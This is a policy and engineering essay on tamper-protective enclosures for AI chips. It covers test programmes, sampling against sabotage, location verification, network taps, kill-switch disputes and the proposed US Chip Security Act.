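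**Samples.** The laboratory should pick trays at random from ordinary production, because a manufacturer that supplies them can prepare good ones, much as Volkswagen modified its cars to pass emissions tests. Most of the trays could contain heaters instead of GPUs and record whether the response would have worked in time. This would save a lot of money, because the four GPUs in a real tray cost $30,000 each, or $120,000 in total. The laboratory still has to test the disablement mechanism on real chips, perhaps ones that failed the manufacturer's quality checks.

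To measure how hard it is to defeat an enclosure for the first time, a laboratory could give each of two teams the full design, 50 practice trays, $5 million and a year. It would record how much time and money each team spent, and how many trays it ruined, before it first got in without setting off the response. This is the most important result for a tray that holds model weights. If both teams fail, the test shows only that those two teams could not get in with those resources.

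**Further devices.** Technicians who did not invent the attack then repeat it on new trays. Suppose each attempt costs $10,000 and each failure would destroy the tray's four GPUs. If a fraction s of attempts succeeds, the average cost of each GPU the attacker frees is

c = [10,000 + (1 − s) × 120,000] / (4s).

At a success rate of 40%, this gives about $51,000, which would deter an attacker who values an unrestricted GPU at $30,000. But a small test can't measure the success rate very accurately.

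| Successful attacks | Range for s (95% confidence) | Cost per freed GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 19–64% | $21,000–141,000 |
| 40 of 100 | 30–50% | $35,000–78,000 |

With 100 trays, even the low end of the cost range is above $30,000, but with 20 the true cost could be well below that. The technicians will also get better with practice, so their last 20 attempts are a better guide to a large operation than their first 20.

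**False alarms.** If a group of trays runs for a total of T tray-years without a false alarm, the true rate is below about 3/T per tray per year, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% would therefore take 3,000 tray-years without a false alarm, for example 3,000 trays running for a year. Those trays would hold 12,000 GPUs, more than any laboratory has to spare, so the trial would have to take place in a working data centre. The enclosures would record alarms with the response disconnected, so a false alarm would do no harm.

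Tests should put the trays through everything that happens in normal use, including sudden changes in load, failed pumps, shipping and especially repairs, because hardware fails often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

Some tests would have to be repeated during production. *Tamper Resistance* warns that a product can pass a test of how quickly its memory fades, then fail it when built with the same make of chip bought a year later. The chip's manufacturer has no reason to keep that property constant, because most of its customers don't care about it.

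### Secret designs and open ones

Makers of protected hardware usually keep their designs secret. Petrie and Aarne link this to hardware favouring the attacker more than cryptography does. A published cipher can stay secure for decades, but an intruder who has a drawing of an enclosure can look for a place the sensors don't cover before touching a real one. Petrie and Aarne also mention rumours of more advanced secret US government projects, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge might be better placed to judge whether an enclosure could withstand an attack by a state.

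Secrecy has a larger drawback between rival states. If the United States supplied sealed enclosures of secret design for Chinese accelerators, China could not rule out a microphone, a radio or a remote trigger for the disablement mechanism. If China supplied the enclosures, the United States could not rule out a deliberate gap in the mesh. In either case the supplier would know the weak points, so secrecy would only hide them from the other party.

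An open design also lets independent researchers look for flaws before anyone installs thousands of enclosures. The design itself need not be secret if each device has its own secrets, such as the random capacitances of an enclosure PUF or the changing patterns of the radio reflectors. An attacker who knows the design still has to learn those secrets for every tray. Publication will make some attacks easier, so the teams in the test programme should have the full drawings. If the parties won't publish everything, they could at least give the complete design to laboratories on both sides.

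Even if a shared design is open, a state that finds a flaw in it could keep the flaw secret and use it on its own accelerators, so a state's failure to report flaws is weak evidence that the design is sound. However, the other side could use the same flaw, so both have some reason to report it.

### Excluding a weakness planted by a rival

The owner and the verifier have different fears at each stage of an enclosure's life, and neither would accept the other working alone.

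| Stage | What the owner could do alone | What the verifier could do alone | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Leave a gap in the sensors | Include a hidden trigger | Both sides study and attack the full design |
| Manufacture | Weaken a few enclosures | Add a transmitter to a few | Both take random samples apart |
| Installation | Wire in a probe before closing the lid | Copy data or damage a GPU | Both watch, and compare the board with reference images |
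| Inspection | Hide altered trays | Invent a violation | Both sign and keep the records |

Random sampling works well for detecting sabotage that affects a small share of the enclosures. Suppose a factory makes 25,000 enclosures and a saboteur weakens 1% of them. If a laboratory recognises 80% of the weakened ones it takes apart, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of about 370. At $5,000 per enclosure, destroying the sample would cost about $1.9 million. The factory should make extra enclosures to replace those destroyed, and the parties should take the sample before anyone installs GPUs.

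Neither side should be able to steer which enclosures are chosen for testing. Each could pick a secret random number and give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it. After exchanging fingerprints, both reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the sample. The fingerprints prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The remaining enclosures have to stay under joint guard until installation, or someone could swap them after the test.

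Sampling does little to protect against a weakness in the design itself. Every sample would contain the weakness, but the laboratory would still have to recognise it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state influencing the design so that a particular kind of laser attack works. They think such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out with confidence, particularly in complex components.

Simpler parts are easier to check. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is an FPGA, whose regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. Its users can also load different but equivalent versions of the circuit, so someone who plants a malicious change at the factory can't know what each part of the chip will do. AMD's older FPGAs have had physical weaknesses, so using an FPGA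 would not replace the enclosure.

If both sides monitor the factory, each can publish its own list of the devices' public keys. Outsiders can compare the lists, and a key that appears on only one suggests that someone has added or swapped a device. Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept a software update only if a set number of parties, such as four out of five, have signed it. No single state could then loosen the rules or impose new ones.

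Each side could also build one of two nested enclosures. A state that wanted to free its own accelerators would have to get through a layer designed and made by its rival, so a weakness planted in its own layer would not be enough. Two enclosures would take up more space, add resistance to heat flow and roughly double the number of false alarms.

Nested enclosures make it hard to decide which layer can trigger the response. Letting either layer erase the keys is fairly safe. But if either can destroy the GPUs, the rival could build a hidden trigger into its layer and wreck a whole data centre. If both layers must detect an intrusion before the GPUs are destroyed, the owner can prevent their destruction by building its layer to never raise an alarm.

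## When evidence is enough and when response is needed

Rival states would not have to settle who can trigger the destruction of a GPU if evidence of tampering were enough by itself. It is enough if four conditions hold:

1. The verifier can reach the hardware and examine it.
2. The verifier can find the tampering and act on it before the owner gains what the rule forbids.
3. Someone can punish the owner severely enough to deter him, or can undo the gain.
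4. The hardware holds no secret whose disclosure, even once, is itself the harm.

If any of these fails, the enclosure has to respond by itself, unless some other measure fills the gap.

A seal is useless on hardware that nobody can inspect. A smuggler who moves a server to a country that admits no inspectors can tear off every seal. The verifier may notice that the server has stopped reporting, but can't get it back.

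An inspector who arrives after a forbidden training run has finished can prove that it took place, but by then the owner has the model.

If cheating brings a gain G and inspectors catch it with probability p, the penalty has to exceed G/p to deter it. For a model worth $500 million and a 50% chance of detection, that threshold is $1 billion. A state that openly leaves a treaty has already decided to bear the penalty, so better seals will not deter it.

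The verifier can revoke a stolen attestation key, but nobody can revoke a stolen copy of a model's weights.

### Whether the verifier acts in time

Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days, a laboratory needs 7 days to confirm that a seal shows tampering, and the authorities need 14 days to decide what to do. An owner who breaks in just after a visit has the longest time before anyone acts:

30 + 7 + 14 = 51 days.

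If the authorities can act as soon as they decide to stop the work, they would stop a 60-day training run nine days before it ends, but a 20-day run would have finished a month before their decision.

More frequent visits alone would not catch the 20-day run. Even with daily visits, the delay would be 22 days, because analysis and decision together take 21. Weekly visits, three days of analysis and seven days to decide would cut the delay to 17 days. The parties could also agree in advance to stop the machine as soon as a seal looks suspicious and keep it off during laboratory analysis. A false alarm would then interrupt honest work, but only for about a week.

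The owner can also shorten the run by using more GPUs. If each GPU averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 60 days on about 48,000 GPUs and 20 days on about 145,000. With 57,000 or more, the owner can finish within 51 days. A schedule that works for one company may therefore be too slow for a larger one, or for the same company after it expands.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise the tampering on their first visit. If they miss it on day 30 and find it on day 60, they act on day 81. Inspectors therefore need to check a large enough sample on each visit to be fairly sure of detecting tampering.

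Stopping a run also doesn't remove everything the owner has gained. By day 51, a 60-day run is 85% complete, and developers save copies of a model as it trains. The latest copy might be nearly as capable as the finished model, so the authorities would have to find and delete the copies. If they consider even a half-trained model unacceptable, they have to act within 30 days, and the 51-day schedule is too slow for the longer run as well.

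### Five governance cases

The table applies the conditions to five uses of an enclosure.

| Case | Condition most likely to fail | Minimum enclosure | Extra measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic audit | Usually none | Sealed tray with its own signing key | Random inspections, protection for whistleblowers, a count of missing GPUs |
| Treaty verification | Timely action | Sealed tray, preferably with an enclosure PUF | Short-notice visits, network and power monitoring, intelligence |
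| Treaty enforcement | Effective punishment | Tamper-responsive enclosure that disables the GPUs | Expiring licences, partners ready to react |
| Exported chips beyond inspection | Access | Tamper-responsive protection that binds the key to the GPU; disablement if the rule must prevent use | Location checks, expiring licences |
| Protection of model weights | No damaging disclosure | Tamper-responsive enclosure that erases keys and cuts power to the memory | Encrypted links, fewer copies of the model |

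A domestic regulator can send inspectors, impose fines and close a facility. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to limit any physical tampering to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. But an owner who reports even 1% of 100,000 GPUs as lost could hide 1,000 of them, which could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. This exceeds the 10²⁵ at which, as Ansari notes, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The regulator should therefore treat missing GPUs as if they had been tampered with.

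Petrie and Aarne suggest that trusted execution environments may be secure enough for domestic regulation without new hardware, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack them. They made this suggestion in April 2025, before researchers showed that a memory interposer costing under $1,000 could defeat such environments. A few employees could carry out that attack quietly, so a sealed tray is a safer minimum.

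In treaty verification, the owner is a state that still wants to appear compliant. It could put hundreds of specialists to work on the enclosure between inspections and may have helped design it. Evidence can still be enough, but it has to be too hard to forge even for much better forgers than a company could hire. An enclosure PUF helps because the forger has to restore the wall's exact electrical properties as well as its appearance. Petrie and Aarne describe this kind of PUF as a mixture of tamper evidence and tamper response.

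The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent for imperfect but useful verification. It has no standing system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The convention has been cited as a case where impromptu inspections between the United States and the Soviet Union discouraged cheating, but it is better evidence of what happens when the verifier has no access.

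Treaty enforcement has to work even against a state that openly violates the treaty. Petrie and Aarne think such a state might assign thousands of experts to remove the controls from its accelerators. An enclosure that disables the GPUs when it detects tampering can delay these experts, though not forever. If the state frees 100 working GPUs a day, it needs about 480 days to collect the 48,000 for a 60-day run of 10²⁶ operations. Its treaty partners can use those months for sanctions, negotiation or their own preparations. With seals alone, they would have only the 60 days of the run.

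### Exported chips and stolen weights

A government can't inspect a chip it has lost track of, but it may be able to check where the chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual proposal, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip proves its identity cryptographically, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance is at most

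d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t the time for the round trip. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from the server, because the answer would take at least 17 milliseconds. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

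A location check shows only where a chip's key is. An owner who extracts the key could leave a laptop in Malaysia to answer the check for a chip running in Shenzhen. Location checks therefore depend on physical protection, even though they look like an alternative to it. The protection can be fairly modest if every chip has its own key, since a smuggler has to repeat the extraction for each one. It has to be on the package or the board, because a smuggler can discard protection that is only on the tray.

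A chip that stops responding has probably been moved somewhere it isn't allowed, but it still works. The exporting government can refuse to sell the buyer more chips, but that is a weak penalty if the buyer was a shell company. If the rule is meant to prevent use in another country, the chip needs either an expiring licence that only the chip's own key can unlock or an enclosure that disables the chip.

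For model weights, stopping the first theft matters most. Petrie and Aarne point to data centres that run finished models and to rogue employees inside training facilities. The enclosure must therefore respond before an intruder reaches the memory wiring, but it doesn't need to destroy the GPU.

An operator can also limit what one breach reveals by spreading a model evenly over the 18 compute trays of an NVL72 rack. A thief who opens one tray then gets only about one eighteenth of the weights. A large data centre runs many copies of the model, so the thief could look for the missing parts in other racks, but each attempt risks setting off another alarm.

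### What researchers recommend

Ansari (April 2026) argues for tamper evidence modeled on nuclear safeguards. Physical protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups. If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave traces that inspections, laboratory analysis or a chip registry can reveal. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a weakness inserted into a whole production run.

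The nuclear model meets the four conditions fairly well in its own field. States agree to admit the IAEA's inspectors, and other governments can penalise a violator. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state might turn it into a weapon in weeks. A regulator of AI hardware would likewise have to base its detection deadlines on how long a forbidden run takes.

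The comparison fails for secrets because a thief can steal weights and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the store. The nuclear model also doesn't suit chips that inspectors can't visit, or a state that openly breaks its commitments. Seals do not reveal the production-run weakness that worries Ansari most, because nobody has to open the enclosure to exploit it. Ansari's standard is therefore right for domestic audits and most treaty verification, if laboratories also take random samples apart.

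Petrie and Aarne base the choice on the type of adversary. They consider evidence enough against a covert adversary, who fears discovery, but think an overt one has to be stopped by disabling the accelerator. This is the better general rule because it accounts for violators who don't mind leaving evidence. But it does not settle every case, because a company that secretly finishes a 20-day run before the authorities act is a covert adversary that evidence does not stop. Petrie and Aarne partly allow for this elsewhere, when they recommend tamper-evident enclosures for accelerators that inspectors can reach and whose misuse does not have to be prevented immediately.

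A third group of proposals relies less on the enclosure around the GPU. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It draws on 18 expert interviews and is a RAND working paper, published before formal peer review.

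A network tap is a device, vetted by both sides, that copies the data passing between accelerators. The owner declares what the cluster was doing, and the verifier's software looks for traffic that doesn't match. The analysis could run on a small cluster that both sides guard, so that neither has to hand its data to the other. A tap works well with existing hardware because nobody has to modify the GPU. It probably also gives off far less heat than a tray of GPUs, so its makers could protect it much like an HSM.

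Taps mainly speed up detection. If a tap exposes a forbidden run on its first day, the delay in the earlier example falls from 51 days to about 22. That is still two days too late for the 20-day run, so the authorities would also have to decide faster.

An owner can try to avoid a network tap by running an extra cable between two machines or by keeping a workload inside one rack, where the data may never reach the tap. The verifier therefore still needs seals or cameras on the cables and sockets. Power meters offer a second check, because hidden work uses electricity. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs at 1,200 watts each, the GPUs use 120 megawatts, so a 1% measurement error could hide about 1,000 of them. Meters with that error are accurate enough to catch a large training run but don't help against someone stealing weights from one machine.

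Baker and colleagues think a full version of each method could verify compliance by itself. However, they expect owners to be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress, and their list of unsolved problems includes tamper-proof server enclosures. Taps and sensors are therefore a good addition to evidence if the verifier has access and can punish a violation. They don't stop a state that removes them, and a tap that copies everything gives spies another place to steal data from.

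### The kill-switch dispute

Disablement alarms governments that import chips. Ansari warns that remote disablement would concentrate power in the few states that make advanced chips, above all the United States. The IAEA, by contrast, can't switch off a member's reactors.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, raised this objection on 31 July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, and claims that NVIDIA had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer wrote that building in kill switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile states.

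There appears to be no public evidence that the H20 had such a switch. But a buyer who has no way to check the chip can't verify a supplier's denial, and would have the same suspicion about any sealed enclosure with a disablement mechanism inside.

One way to reduce the danger of a sudden remote shutdown is to use a local trigger with no network connection, which a rival could set off only by sending someone into the building. This removes most of the danger, provided the buyer can inspect the design and take samples apart to look for a hidden receiver. But a local trigger doesn't stop an owner who breaks a rule without opening the enclosure. Stopping such an owner requires a guarantee processor or a licence, which someone has to control.

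A second reply is to share that control. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Ansari reports similar ideas for a consensus among independent jurisdictions, but finds that nobody has designed such a system in detail.

The details of shared control matter because they determine what happens when the parties disagree. Suppose five states share control and any decision needs four of them. If the chips run until four states vote to stop them, any two states can block enforcement, and one of the two may be the violator. If the chips stop unless four states vote to renew their licences, any two states can shut down everyone else's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes a baseline set of rules as a fallback. If the chips kept running under basic limits during a dispute,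 neither pair of states would get everything it wanted.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that two rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's chips, since each would want to make an enclosure the other can't defeat. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for the enclosure but not for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival's chips. An enclosure that can destroy a GPU raises the same worry. To deal with backdoors, Aarne and Petrie would keep the builder away from the finished chips, which again makes a local trigger essential.

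The simplest reply is to leave out disablement. An enclosure that only records tampering gives a rival nothing to trigger. If the enclosure erases keys, a rival could stop a data centre from certifying its work until an inspector issued new ones, but the GPUs would survive. Either design should satisfy a reasonable buyer in treaty verification. In treaty enforcement, no reply fully removes the objection, because the states have asked for hardware that one of them can't keep using after it breaks the agreement. They would have to accept the remaining risk as part of the treaty, as they accept inspectors.

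### US chip-security legislation

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported AI chips, but the proposed law would not require a tamper-protective enclosure. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for the past half century.

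The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the act in March. By November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed it among the measures already in the Senate's version of the defense bill. According to Eastland, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and negotiators made few changes to it.

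The most detailed version from 2026 is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered in the House in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. An enclosure could qualify, because the definition includes physical security mechanisms. An exporter could also comply without adding a seal, because the definition covers on-site audits, periodic attestations by a reliable company and location checks by a trusted server.

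The final rule may require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, including when there is evidence of tampering. But a company can only report tampering that leaves evidence, and the text doesn't require hardware that would produce such evidence.

Huizenga's amendment would first require the department to assess, within two years, methods of preventing tampering, including their cost, their effect on performance and any new weaknesses they might introduce. The department would also have to estimate how much it would cost someone to defeat these methods on a large scale, which is the figure a test programme for enclosures should produce. It could then require improved mechanisms within another two years. If Congress kept this timetable and the law took effect in December 2026, a requirement for physical protection might not arrive until December 2030.

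The text also partly answers the kill-switch objection. It does not direct the department to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. A similar clause was in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, about two weeks before Beijing summoned NVIDIA. But the clause does not forbid the department from requiring these things, and a suspicious foreign buyer would notice that.

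The government would depend heavily on companies to do the checking. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the committee's version of the bill would create work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It expects these employees to write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people with those duties could not also inspect data centres around the world. Company checks may be unreliable, since in the Supermicro case the manufacturer's own auditor allegedly accepted photographs of dummy servers.

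NVIDIA has begun to support chip tracking before the law requires it. An industry group that includes the company previously called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that NVIDIA now requires neoclouds (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. If that software relies on keys inside the GPU, an owner who extracts them could make a diverted chip appear to be where it belongs.
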